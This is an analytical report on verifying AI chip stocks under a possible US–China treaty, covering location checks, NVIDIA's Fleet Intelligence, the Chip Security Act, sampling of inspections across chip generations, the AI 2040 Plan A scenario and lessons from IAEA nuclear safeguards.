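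The CSET researchers also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips each method would find per dollar. Physical inspections never did better than timed replies on this measure. The comparison does not apply to chips that cannot sign a reply.

CSET concludes that the US could deploy the system at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* had estimated in 2024 that a software-only version would cost under $1 million for several years. CSET expects the system to generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that its shortcomings have received too little attention. It recommends keeping physical inspections to follow up the leads.

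CSET also wants a single body to know where each chip should be, even after several changes of owner. Under a treaty, the chip registry could do this. CSET wants the servers to be run by a third party that the Bureau of Industry and Security has certified. China would be unlikely to accept an operator certified by an American export agency, so under a treaty a neutral organisation would need to run them.

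### NVIDIA's tool and the Chip Security Act

NVIDIA already offers location software through Fleet Intelligence, a free, optional service introduced in December 2025 that data-centre operators install on their servers to monitor their chips. According to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, the service estimates location from the delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers, about as precisely as other internet-based services can. On the newest chips, it also performs attestation, in which the chip signs evidence of its identity and firmware. NVIDIA checks this evidence daily or on demand. The stronger form of location check requires timing the signed reply, which NVIDIA does not say it does.

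On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. The tool covered just over 100,000 chips, less than 1% of the Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell chips NVIDIA had sold by the end of 2025. NVIDIA will also keep visiting customers' sites to check that its products are still there.

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require some form of checking for exports. A House committee approved it in March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In mid-November, lawmakers were still negotiating its inclusion in the annual defence bill and expected a final text in December (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

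The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on covered chips. The department can choose timed replies, on-site audits or another method. Rehman objects that the audits only have to be "periodic", which would let owners prepare for them, whereas nuclear inspectors come at random or at short notice. For a treaty, the bigger gap is that the requirement applies only when somebody exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so an A100 that stays with its owner would never trigger it.

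The chip industry has questioned whether tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). NVIDIA put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests to confirm his account. NVIDIA's tool makes his account believable for Blackwell chips, but less so for older ones.

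### Which generations can sign

| Generation | Fleet Intelligence | Signed proof of identity and firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin and Blackwell | Yes | Yes |
| Hopper | Yes | Not through Fleet Intelligence, but the H100 can do it in another mode |
| Ampere | No | Some plug-in cards, depending on the version |
| Volta | No | Probably not |

The H100, a Hopper chip, has a usable attestation key, since Intel runs an attestation service that accepts both the H100 and the B200 (Intel, 2026). NVIDIA's own tool supports attestation only on Blackwell and newer chips, according to its *DEB Installation* guide. Intel's service uses confidential computing, a mode that protects data from whoever operates the machine, while attestation in NVIDIA's tool works only outside that mode. A treaty could require owners to switch the mode on, or NVIDIA could perhaps extend its tool to Hopper with a software update.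 In December 2025 an NVIDIA official said that the company was examining options for Hopper and Ampere, according to The Standard.

Hopper also has the largest effect on how many chips location verification could cover. If the other Hopper models can sign messages as the H100 can, about 82% of the Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 have this ability, compared with 30% if only Blackwell chips do.

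Ampere cards are a less clear case. During a parts shortage, NVIDIA began selling the 80-gigabyte A100 plug-in card and five other Ampere cards with and without a separate security chip. According to Lenovo Press, cards without the chip cannot attest to their firmware but can install secure firmware updates. An update might let such a card answer a landmark server, but it could not add a hardware key that the owner cannot read. Cards with the chip are better candidates, although NVIDIA has not said it will support them.

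The two versions have different part numbers, so a chip registry should record these as well as the model name. Lenovo Press says owners can mix the versions when they upgrade, so an inspector could not check one card in a server and assume the others are the same. The shortage notice covers plug-in cards and does not show what the A100 modules in NVIDIA's eight-chip servers can do.

### Checking chips that cannot sign

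Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. Only the first relies on security features built into the chip, and they say that chips with weak security may need replacing. Two layers use equipment outside the chip. Network taps copy the data passing between chips, and analog sensors measure things like power use. The last three layers are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence, and all three should work for chips of any age.

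Inspectors can compare total power readings with the owner's account of the jobs being run. A hall of 5,000 A100s can draw 2 megawatts for the chips alone. If the declared jobs account for 1 megawatt and the meter shows 1.8, the owner may be running something else. To judge how much power the declared jobs should use, inspectors need to re-run samples of them, as in Shavit's scheme.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 draft, describes network taps that engineers could add to existing hardware. Each tap records the traffic and computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors receive only the hashes, and the owner keeps the data. Later, the inspectors pick intervals at random, and the owner must bring the matching data to an isolated computer system, which checks the work and releases only the kind of answer both sides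 agreed on beforehand. Unlike a location check, this could reveal a forbidden run on declared chips.

The design is meant to use existing components and take weeks or months to install. The aim is for it to cost less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. These targets are harder to meet for old chips because they are worth less. Suppose the equipment for a hall of 5,000 H100s, at $31,000 each, costs 1% of the chips' value, or about $1.6 million. The same equipment in a hall of 5,000 A100s, at $6,000 each, would cost about 5% of the chips' value, and roughly three times as much per unit of computing power. Slower connections in the older hall might make the taps somewhat cheaper.

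Taps and sensors also need protection from the owner. The design calls for random inspections of the equipment and continuous monitoring of who enters the data centre. It treats seals and cameras as useful extra layers that would not stop a highly capable state on their own.

Permanent equipment may not be worth installing for small groups of old chips. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to the use of thousands of chips over several months. For a department with 60 A100s, inspectors would more likely visit to count the chips and perhaps seal the server cabinets so that the next visit goes faster. A video call would be cheaper, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that owners could stage it or use AI to fake the pictures.

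### Where the inspectors' hours go

If new chips can be checked automatically and old ones need visits, inspectors can shift most of their work to the old ones. This example assumes that a visit takes 40 hours of staff time and an automatic check takes 0.1 hours, which are not published figures. For the chips sold by the end of 2025, the sampling rule derived from Shavit's proposal requires 18 checks on Ampere, 141 on Hopper and 261 on Blackwell to give a 95% chance of noticing that 100,000 H100-equivalents have left their declared sites.

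| Method | Ampere hours | Hopper hours | Blackwell hours | Ampere's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits for every check | 720 | 5,640 | 10,440 | 4% |
| Automatic checks on Blackwell | 720 | 5,640 | 26 | 11% |
| Automatic checks on Hopper and Blackwell | 720 | 14 | 26 | 95% |
| The same, plus a visit after one automatic check in ten | 720 | 578 | 1,070 | 30% |

In the third row, Ampere chips take up 95% of the hours but have about 5% of the computing power, even though the number of checks is still proportional to computing power. In the second row, which assumes that H100s (Hopper) need visits too, H100s take up most of the staff's time, and the total is more than eight times as high.

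The landmark servers would probably contact every chip, and staff would follow up on those that didn't reply. Some chips would fail to reply for innocent reasons. If one chip in a thousand were offline on a given day, 9.3 million Hopper and Blackwell chips would produce about 9,300 cases a day, far too many to visit. Inspectors could instead visit only sites where many chips stop replying at once, but a violator might then avoid a visit by removing chips slowly.

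If a chip sends no timed reply, inspectors also cannot tell remotely whether it is switched off, still in its box, or running in a secret hall with no internet connection. Avellar and Grunewald note that the method reveals little about chips during shipping and warehousing. New chips could therefore need many visits in the months before anyone installs them.

### Can inspectors trust the automatic checks?

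A government can do much more than a smuggler to defeat these checks, because it has physical possession of the chips, expert laboratories and time. Tee and Happel write in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that attackers with physical access could extract the keys. A violator could then load the keys onto ordinary computers in the declared hall. Those computers would answer every landmark server on time while the real chips trained a model elsewhere. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against tampering by well-resourced attackers, potentially including states, as an open challenge.

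Extracting 100,000 keys would be slow if each chip had to go through a laboratory, but a flaw in the firmware could expose many keys at once. Who made the chips also matters. The network-tap design treats any chip from the other side as untrusted, even after inspection. By that standard, China would not rely on NVIDIA's keys, and the United States would not rely on Huawei's.

The fourth row of the table adds 26 visits to Blackwell sites and 14 to Hopper sites to account for some of this distrust. But if the violator has copied the keys, only those visits can reveal the missing chips, and the chance of detection is about 26% for either generation. To bring it back to 95%, inspectors would have to make every check in person, as in the first row, where Ampere gets 4% of the hours.

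The share of human effort that should go to old chips therefore depends heavily on how far inspectors trust the keys in new ones. With the assumed costs, Ampere chips should still get more than half of the inspectors' hours only if fewer than about 4% of the automatic checks lead to a visit. A rate that low may be realistic against smugglers, but it would be optimistic against a state until independent experts have tried hard to extract the keys and failed.

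Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by hardware fingerprints instead of stored keys. Their method recognized chips it had seen before with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. If it also works on large numbers of chips, it might let inspectors identify A100s and V100s that have no key.

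## Plan A and the chips that are never declared

Location checks, keys and fingerprints work only on chips that inspectors know about. *AI 2040* describes how two rival governments might deal with the chips they don't know about. The AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, released this scenario in July 2026. In Plan A, the policy it recommends, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence and to delay it until 2040. Each government monitors almost all of the other's AI computing power.

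### What owners declare in the first year

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarizes how the deal starts. All new training runs stop, but companies may keep running finished models in data centres retrofitted with monitoring devices. The main data-centre owners and their suppliers, including the chip factories, publish their large purchases and sales. Analysts from many countries study the lists, and each side sends inspectors to the other's sites.

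Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million, declare first. Within a year, governments account for the holdings of every company with more than 0.001% of the world's computing power, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents in the scenario. This threshold equals about 8,900 A100s and is 175 times the limit in MIRI's draft agreement.

Because the second threshold is a share of the world total, it rises as the total grows. At the end of 2025, when makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, the 0.001% threshold would have been 200. A company whose only AI chips were 5,000 A100s, or about 1,600 H100-equivalents, would have had to declare them then, but in 2029 it would fall below the threshold and its chips would leave the register without anyone hiding them.

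### Three figures for the undeclared share

The figure most often quoted for Plan A is that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. It comes from Scott Alexander's blog post *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, credits the estimate to the scenario's supplement on covert projects. According to Hamamoto, in the scenario's main text each side is confident by the end of the first year that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI computing power.

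In the main text, about 1% of the computing power sold cannot be traced to a final location, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or because owners had decommissioned the chips. Half of this later turns up in data centres that analysts find in satellite images. Both governments offer money and legal amnesty to anyone who comes forward about the remaining 0.5%.

These are the authors' estimates of how well a search would go, and no government has tried one. The estimates also use different units. NVIDIA had sold about 11.3 million Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell chips by the end of 2025, and 1.5% of them is about 170,000 chips. If the missing chips were all A100s, they would have the computing power of about 53,000 H100s, which is about half of the 100,000 H100-equivalents used as the violation threshold in the sampling example. If they were all Blackwells, they would have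 the computing power of about 424,000 H100s, more than four times that threshold.

### How large the remainder could be

If the installed base has the computing power of 15 million H100s, a round number used for illustration, then 1.5% of that power equals 225,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, that much hardware could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 13 days.

The undeclared computing power would be split among governments. About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 is in the United States and 10% is in China. If each country hid 1.5% of its share, the United States would have 162,000 hidden H100-equivalents and China would have 22,500.

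By 2029 the same percentage would represent many more chips. If 2,800 H100-equivalents are 0.001% of the world total, the total is 280 million, and 1.5% of that is 4.2 million. With today's national shares, China could be hiding about 420,000 H100-equivalents and the United States about 3 million. At the lower figure of 0.5%, 1.4 million would be undeclared worldwide.

The outcome after the deal depends on new production. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The table applies that rate to the base of 15 million without subtracting chips that wear out.

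| Years after the deal | Installed base (H100-equivalents) | Hidden if 1.5% of new chips also escape | Hidden if governments track every new chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 million | 225,000 | 225,000 (1.5%) |
| 1 | 50 million | 743,000 | 225,000 (0.45%) |
| 2 | 163 million | 2.5 million | 225,000 (0.14%) |
| 3 | 539 million | 8.1 million | 225,000 (0.04%) |

Growth could be slower. At the recent pace of 2.6-fold a year, the third column would reach 4.0 million after three years, still almost 18 times the original amount.

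Tracking new chips has to be far more accurate than 98.5%. In the three years covered by the table, owners add 524 million H100-equivalents. If one in 2,300 went missing, the loss would equal everything the governments failed to find at the start. This is a strong argument for putting effort into new chips.

### A percentage can leave out a whole generation

Inspectors could meet the 98.5% target without finding a single A100. By the extrapolation used earlier, makers will have sold about 45 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and the target would let inspectors miss 1.5% of that, or 675,000. If chips last five years on average, between 1.2 and 1.7 million Ampere chips would still be working, with the computing power of 380,000 to 540,000 H100s. That would be enough for at least three violations of 100,000 H100-equivalents each.

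By 2029 the same would be nearly true of Hopper. NVIDIA had sold about 4.7 million H100-equivalents of Hopper chips by the end of 2025, and the permitted remainder would be 4.2 million.

A treaty could avoid this by capping the missing computing power at a fixed number of H100-equivalents instead of a percentage. To keep it below 100,000, governments would have to locate 99.3% of a total of 15 million, but 99.96% of a total of 280 million. They could also report the share they have found for each chip generation, which would at least show where the gaps are.

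### Following new chips and finding existing ones

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten separate three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips into monitored sites, and finding existing chips. They expect the search for existing chips to fail first as the computing power needed for a violation falls.

New chips are easier to track because only a few companies are involved in making them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that the factories need. Inspectors can follow each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. If that fails, governments can halt production.

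Koopmanschap and Barten argue that this method does not stop working at any particular cluster size, because inspectors track each chip individually. As the threshold fell, smaller thefts would matter more and secret factories might eventually become practical, though they consider them infeasible today.

Existing chips have already left this narrow channel. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's public research to estimate how many could be found. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78%, to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China, and 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

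A million is about 5% of the 20.2 million total, more than three times the share that Plan A leaves undeclared. Governments could do better than public researchers by demanding customer records from NVIDIA and TSMC, as Plan A assumes they would. But the total probably omits many of the oldest chips, because Epoch AI's sales data starts in 2022.

Inspectors may also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI's work on large data centres located only 15% of the 20.2 million chips, although it did not look for small sites. Conversely, Epoch AI's *STACK Infrastructure NVA02* describes a data centre in Manassas, Virginia, with an estimated 61,000 H100-equivalents and no known chip owner. Inspectors could visit the building, but they would not know whose declaration to compare it with.

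### How small a site inspectors can find

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is trying to hide them. A site of that size draws about 10 megawatts. They cite a program for classifying satellite images that recognized every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, and there are many more of them to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, the power needed for about 100 H100s. They cannot rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if its owner is actively hiding it, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

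Plan A acknowledges that the limit of 10,000 rests on a single analysis of public information. Intelligence agencies might find smaller sites. The number is not a physical limit, and a state might make its largest secret site hard to see.

The limit also depends on the chip's generation, because satellite images and electricity records show a site's power use better than its computing power. The next table scales the 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s by each chip's rated power, except for Rubin, where it uses NVIDIA's figure of 2,500 watts of site power per chip.

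| Chip | Chips in a 10-megawatt site | H100-equivalents at 16 bits | Power for 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 23,300 | 2,900 | 339 megawatts |
| A100 | 17,500 | 5,500 | 181 megawatts |
| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 megawatts |
| B200 | 5,800 | 13,300 | 75 megawatts |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 16,000 | 62 megawatts |

A search for large electricity users should therefore detect a project that uses A100s at about half the computing power at which it would detect one that uses H100s, and a third of the level for Rubin chips. This partly makes up for the poor records of old chips. It helps less if the chips are scattered among universities and small companies, where each site draws far less than 10 megawatts.

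Inspectors are therefore better off tracking new chips and searching for old ones. At a few factories, they can record nearly every chip that leaves, but no factory audit can locate an A100 that changed hands in 2023. Whether a chip counts as new depends on the date of the deal, not the chip's launch date. A Rubin chip bought a month before the deal is also existing stock, but its seller probably still knows where it went, and it is more likely than an A100 to be in a large data centre.

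Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if governments track all new production, they need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement begins. They would have to keep searching for as long as new chips continued to escape tracking.

### Can anyone check the opening declaration?

A declaration is useful only if the other side can tell when it is wrong. China is the hardest case, because many of its chips never appeared in a legal export record. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total.

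These figures imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents, and 1.5% of that is 30,000. The range for smuggling alone spans more than 40 times that number. If the Chinese government left out 30,000, American analysts could not detect the omission by comparing the declaration with their own estimate.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls the question in its title unanswered and estimates the answer in two ways. One adds up the chips China has obtained by every possible route, and the other works out how much computing power Chinese companies need to train and run their models. Governments could compare a country's declaration with both kinds of estimate, which might expose a country that left out half of its chips but not one that left out a fiftieth.

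Defending Plan A, Astral Codex Ten argues that finding existing chips is only slightly harder than controlling new ones, because most are in enormous data centres and customer records show where the rest went. A chip smuggled into China can still be declared there, and the amnesty gives its owner a reason to do so. But customer records don't help find chips whose sellers lied about the buyer. Confidence that the last few per cent had been found would have to come from inspections, informants and intelligence, and the published percentages are a forecast of how well those would work.

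Much of the equipment for monitoring declared chips isn't ready either. David (in Somerville) (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. According to Astral Codex Ten, the monitoring technology should take one or two years to prepare. At the start of a deal, governments would therefore depend on the methods that work for chips of any age.

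### Would the two governments agree?

According to Hamamoto, five of Plan A's authors put the chance of it happening at between 3% and 15%, and consider a race at nearly full speed the most likely outcome. In two of the alternative futures that Plan A describes, the United States refuses to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. In one, this leaves other countries unable to check American promises, and in the other it causes the negotiations to fail.

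Astral Codex Ten suggests that China might accept because its government also worries about social disruption and loss of control, and because China is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. These reasons do not explain why the United States would give up a lead, so the scenario assumes that American leaders make good decisions.

Readers who discussed the plan with the AI Futures Project disagreed about whether either side would comply. One argued that each country can always gain power by building a stronger AI than the deal allows, so both have a reason to cheat no matter how dangerous they think AI is. Another replied that countries sometimes keep their commitments even when cheating would benefit them.

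According to Hamamoto, Plan A's deterrent is that each country builds its new data centres where the other could destroy or seize them if the deal collapsed, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. This threat covers new chips, which governments can send to the agreed sites, but not A100s that neither government has located.

### How much the remainder matters

According to Astral Codex Ten, the project calculated that a country using its hidden 1.5% would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. The deal is supposed to achieve its purpose before then. The calculation depends on algorithms improving slowly. Astral Codex Ten accepts that once a university's hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, no deal of this kind can work.

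One reader objected that the plan leaves researchers free to publish more efficient methods, which a hidden project could then use. A project member answered that Plan A includes significant efforts to slow such progress. It does so partly by favouring larger training runs over new algorithms, because governments can't take back an idea the way they can switch off a data centre.

The danger also depends on whether the monitored companies keep improving their AI. Another reader proposed destroying the factories and many existing chips instead. A project member replied that a covert project with 100,000 GPUs would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A, but might gain one after such a shutdown. The hidden project falls further behind while permitted AI keeps improving, but can slowly take the lead if everyone else stops. The reader was less worried, and thought spies were over 70% likely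 to uncover a secret project in a world that had destroyed its chip factories.

The progress of permitted AI affects how hard inspectors should look for old chips. Under a freeze like the one in MIRI's draft, a few hundred thousand undeclared A100s could break the agreement. Under Plan A, they would be tolerable for longer because their share of the world's computing power keeps shrinking. This holds only if a hidden project using them cannot copy or steal the methods of the companies ahead of it.

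One reader pointed out that hidden chips also wear out. If chips last five years on average, with the 1.5-year spread used earlier, only about 2% of those bought new in 2029 would still work in 2037, and almost none in 2040. Even with a nine-year average, about 9% would still work in 2040. A project that needed more than a decade would therefore have to replace most of its chips, and if governments were tracking every new chip, the replacements could come only from other hidden stock.

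## How nuclear inspectors divide effort among materials

The IAEA has spent decades deciding how closely to watch materials that vary widely in their usefulness to a bomb-maker. It applied its checks, called safeguards, in 190 states in 2024, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Unlike hidden chips, which wear out, a bomb's worth of plutonium that a government hid in 2029 would still be usable in 2040 and for thousands of years afterwards.

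The IAEA grades material by how much of it a bomb would take and how quickly a state could use it. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount that might be enough to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in processing. The conversion time is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts if it already had the factories and had practised. Both figures in the table come from the agency's 2022 glossary. The last column, from the 2001 glossary, shows how quickly inspectors aim to notice that a significant quantity has gone missing.

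| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a pure compound | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | the same | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 3–12 months | 1 year |

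Bombs and most reactors rely on a form of uranium called uranium-235. Uranium counts as highly enriched if at least 20% of it is uranium-235.

### Twelve visits or one

Suppose one facility stores 80 kg of separated plutonium, and another stores 19 tonnes of reactor fuel enriched to 4%, which contains about 750 kg of uranium-235. Each facility holds ten significant quantities. To meet the detection goals, inspectors would check the plutonium 12 times a year and the fuel once. They would check a pond of spent fuel containing 80 kg of plutonium four times a year. The agency accepts longer intervals in states where it has concluded that everything has been declared.

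Inspectors can check the reactor fuel less often because a state would have to enrich it further before making a bomb. They still check it because a state could do so. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that a state can rearrange the centrifuges that make reactor fuel to make bomb material. Baker also cites critics who say modern enrichment is too fast for these intervals. If a state needed only three months to enrich the fuel, a yearly visit would come in time only if the state took the fuel during the three months before the visit, a quarter of the year.

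Significant quantities are easy to translate into chips. If a violation requires 100,000 H100-equivalents at 16-bit precision, a significant quantity is about 25,000 Rubin chips, 100,000 H100s, 317,000 A100s or 791,000 V100s.

The inspection timetable is harder to apply to chips. Reactor fuel needs more processing before it can be used in a weapon, but an A100 already in a working cluster can start a forbidden run the day its owner decides to. The 317,000 A100s would also finish at about the same time as the 100,000 H100s. A treaty that classed A100s as low-grade and required only yearly checks would therefore discount them twice, once for their lower speed and once for a delay that mostly doesn't exist. A violator who had to gather scattered chips first would face some delay.

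A better interval between visits would be the time a hall needs to complete a violation. The next table converts the earlier training times, which assume 10,000 chips and a 16-bit run of 10^25 FLOP, into numbers of visits.

| Chips in the hall | Days to finish the run | Visits a year at that interval |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 231 | 1.6 |
| A100 | 93 | 3.9 |
| H100 | 29 | 12.5 |
| B200 | 13 | 28 |
| Rubin | 7 | 50 |

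The spread looks much like the nuclear one, but it comes entirely from the computing power in each hall. A hall with 31,700 A100s would need as many visits as the H100 hall, so this timetable divides effort the same way compute-weighted sampling does.

A late inspection is also less useful for chips that keep no log than for plutonium. Inspectors who arrive late can still find that plutonium is missing, but counting A100s won't reveal a finished training run, because the chips are all still in their racks.

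The IAEA plans its samples around two detection probabilities, 90% ("high") and 20% ("low"). A treaty could copy this by setting 90% for Hopper and 20% for Ampere. With the end-2024 stock and the same threshold, inspectors would make 2 Ampere checks instead of 19, but a violator using A100s would go undetected four times in five.

### When material leaves the books

Under the standard agreement, safeguards on material end when the IAEA determines that it has been consumed, diluted until it is useless for nuclear purposes, or made practically impossible to recover. The material's age is not a reason to end safeguards, and the owner does not make the decision. The stricter agreements that many states have signed since 1997 also require governments to report where they move or process certain waste after safeguards on it have ended.

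For chips, the equivalent is certified destruction, as in MIRI's draft. A buyer can gather up A100s scattered among small owners, so scattering them is not equivalent to diluting nuclear material. For small amounts, the nuclear rules let a state ask the IAEA to exempt material up to set limits, but the state has to bring it back under safeguards before storing or processing it with safeguarded material. States with the stricter agreements also report the quantity, use and location of much of what they have exempted. A chip treaty could likewise exempt a department's 50 A100s from inspection and still list them in the registry.

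When a state exports nuclear material, its safeguards on that material end only once the receiving state has taken responsibility for it. If the same rule applied to second-hand A100s, the seller's government would remain responsible for the chips until the buyer's government had registered them.

### Looking for the easiest route

Between 1988 and 1995, the IAEA developed standard criteria that set the same checks for each type of facility and material in every country. It assumed that any state might be able to turn diverted material into a bomb. The larger problem turned out to be undeclared facilities. Iraq came close to making nuclear weapons in secret, partly in buildings next to declared ones, and Baker reports that the programme was discovered only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

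The IAEA now plans its checks for each state as a whole. Its analysts list the technically plausible routes to one significant quantity of bomb-ready metal. On one route, a state takes declared spent fuel, secretly extracts the plutonium at a declared plant and makes the metal at a hidden site. The analysts set detection targets for steps along these routes and concentrate effort on the most important ones. They don't try to judge whether the government wants a bomb. In Baker's example, if a state seems to have no plant for extracting plutonium, inspectors might check its spent fuel less often and its enrichment plants more.

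For chips, this approach would divide inspections differently in different countries. A country whose only accelerators are 20,000 A100s cannot reach 100,000 H100-equivalents, so a declaration and an occasional visit might be enough. China could commit a violation with its H20s alone, and it also has many smuggled chips. In the United States, which has most of the computing power, diverting new chips from a large hall may be easier than collecting old ones. A single worldwide ratio of Ampere visits to Blackwell visits would suit neither China nor the United States.

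The IAEA also considers how well a state accounts for its own nuclear material and how much it cooperates. Chip inspectors could likewise visit a country's older data halls less often if its government's chip registry matched NVIDIA's sales records. This would be contentious, because Baker finds that nuclear negotiators pressed for equal treatment, and China would probably resist checks that the United States did not face.

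### Baker's conclusions for AI chips

Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity from a facility under a standard safeguards agreement. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret facilities instead, and inspectors working under those agreements missed them. As the theory of inspection games predicts, the violators avoided the places inspectors were watching. Four countries are a small sample, but they are better evidence of what governments do than any simulation. They also suggest that extra visits to declared A100s would not find undeclared ones. The agency investigated secret facilities in four states, and in three of them it did so mainly because of tips from intelligence services.

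Baker is cautiously optimistic about AI. The study concludes that governments could reduce the foreseeable problems to ones that nuclear inspectors have already managed, if they develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets and set up an incomplete inspection system early, with the authority to expand it.

The IAEA's inspection rules expanded in stages. In 1961 they covered only reactors below 100 megawatts of thermal power, and in 1964 the agency extended them to larger reactors. This supports starting with the newest chips. But according to Baker, changes that needed approval from national legislatures took years longer, and some states still haven't adopted them. A treaty should therefore give inspectors legal authority over old chips from the beginning, even if they inspect the new ones first.

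Baker's own scheme keeps accounts only of "cutting-edge" AI chips and doesn't specify which models those are. If the term means the best chips currently on sale, A100s would drop out of the accounts while they still worked, whereas nuclear material stays in the accounts as long as it is usable. Baker also suggests that owners could store chips until they are unusable or obsolete before destroying them, so that faking the destruction would gain the owners little. The wait could be long, since A100s were still in demand in 2026 and chips in storage probably age more slowly than chips in use.

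Baker assumes that the world has 2.5 billion chips and that a violation needs 10,000 to 100,000 of them. A 90% chance of detecting a violation would then take 58,000 to 580,000 checks a year. The IAEA examines about 25,000 seals and, on Baker's rough estimate, 140,000 other items a year, so the upper figure is about three and a half times the nuclear workload. Real stocks are far smaller. For the 11.3 million Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025, the same formula gives about 260 checks if a violation takes 100,000 chips. But the formula counts every chip equally, unlike compute-weighted sampling.

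### Inspections between rivals

Panda (2026) argues in *Trust, but P(verify)* that people writing about AI often confuse two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks civilian programmes inside states, while parties to an arms control treaty check each other. Under an agreement between the United States and China, the two countries would check each other, as in arms control, and the IAEA offers little precedent for that. In states with nuclear weapons, including these two, the IAEA inspects only facilities it selects from a list the government provides. Neither country has accepted inspection of everything it owns.

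Arms control inspectors also make far fewer visits than IAEA inspectors. Baker counts about 2,900 IAEA inspections a year, whereas the main US–Soviet and US–Russian treaties allowed between 10 and 28. Suppose an inspectorate had 28 visits a year to cover the end-2024 stock of NVIDIA chips, and every chip kept a reliable log. If it allocated visits in proportion to computing power, about six would go to Ampere sites, and the chance of catching a violation of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be only about 51%. With a quota that small, inspectors would have to rely mainly on seals, sensors and remote checks. The number of visits is also a poor measure of how thorough an agreement is. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) looks at ways to measure the intensity of verification.

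Politics may determine the number of inspections. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that neither number came from a technical expert. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which needed intrusive inspection. AI negotiators could leave out old chips for the same reason. Daley's test case is a US–Chinese agreement to declare large training runs on "covered chips". If A100s weren't covered, a training run on them would need no declaration, however large.

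Daley also argues that improving one part of AI verification can make another worse, since giving inspectors the access they need to reassure one side may reveal the other side's secrets. This may be a reason to send human inspectors to data halls with older chips, because companies probably train their most valuable models on newer ones.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper with Chinese and Western authors, describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. It says some methods are more mature than others and calls for research that both countries can trust. It does not claim that the two governments are ready for inspections.

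### How chips differ from plutonium

The IAEA's significant quantities were the same in 2022 as in 2001. According to Baker, some critics think they were always too high, by a factor of two to eight. The physics of a bomb has not changed, but the computing power needed for a given AI ability keeps falling, which is a reason to keep old chips in the registry and to watch smaller groups of them.

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so the IAEA can never disregard a missing batch. Chips wear out much sooner, however, so inspectors can eventually stop searching for a generation once too few working chips remain for a violation.

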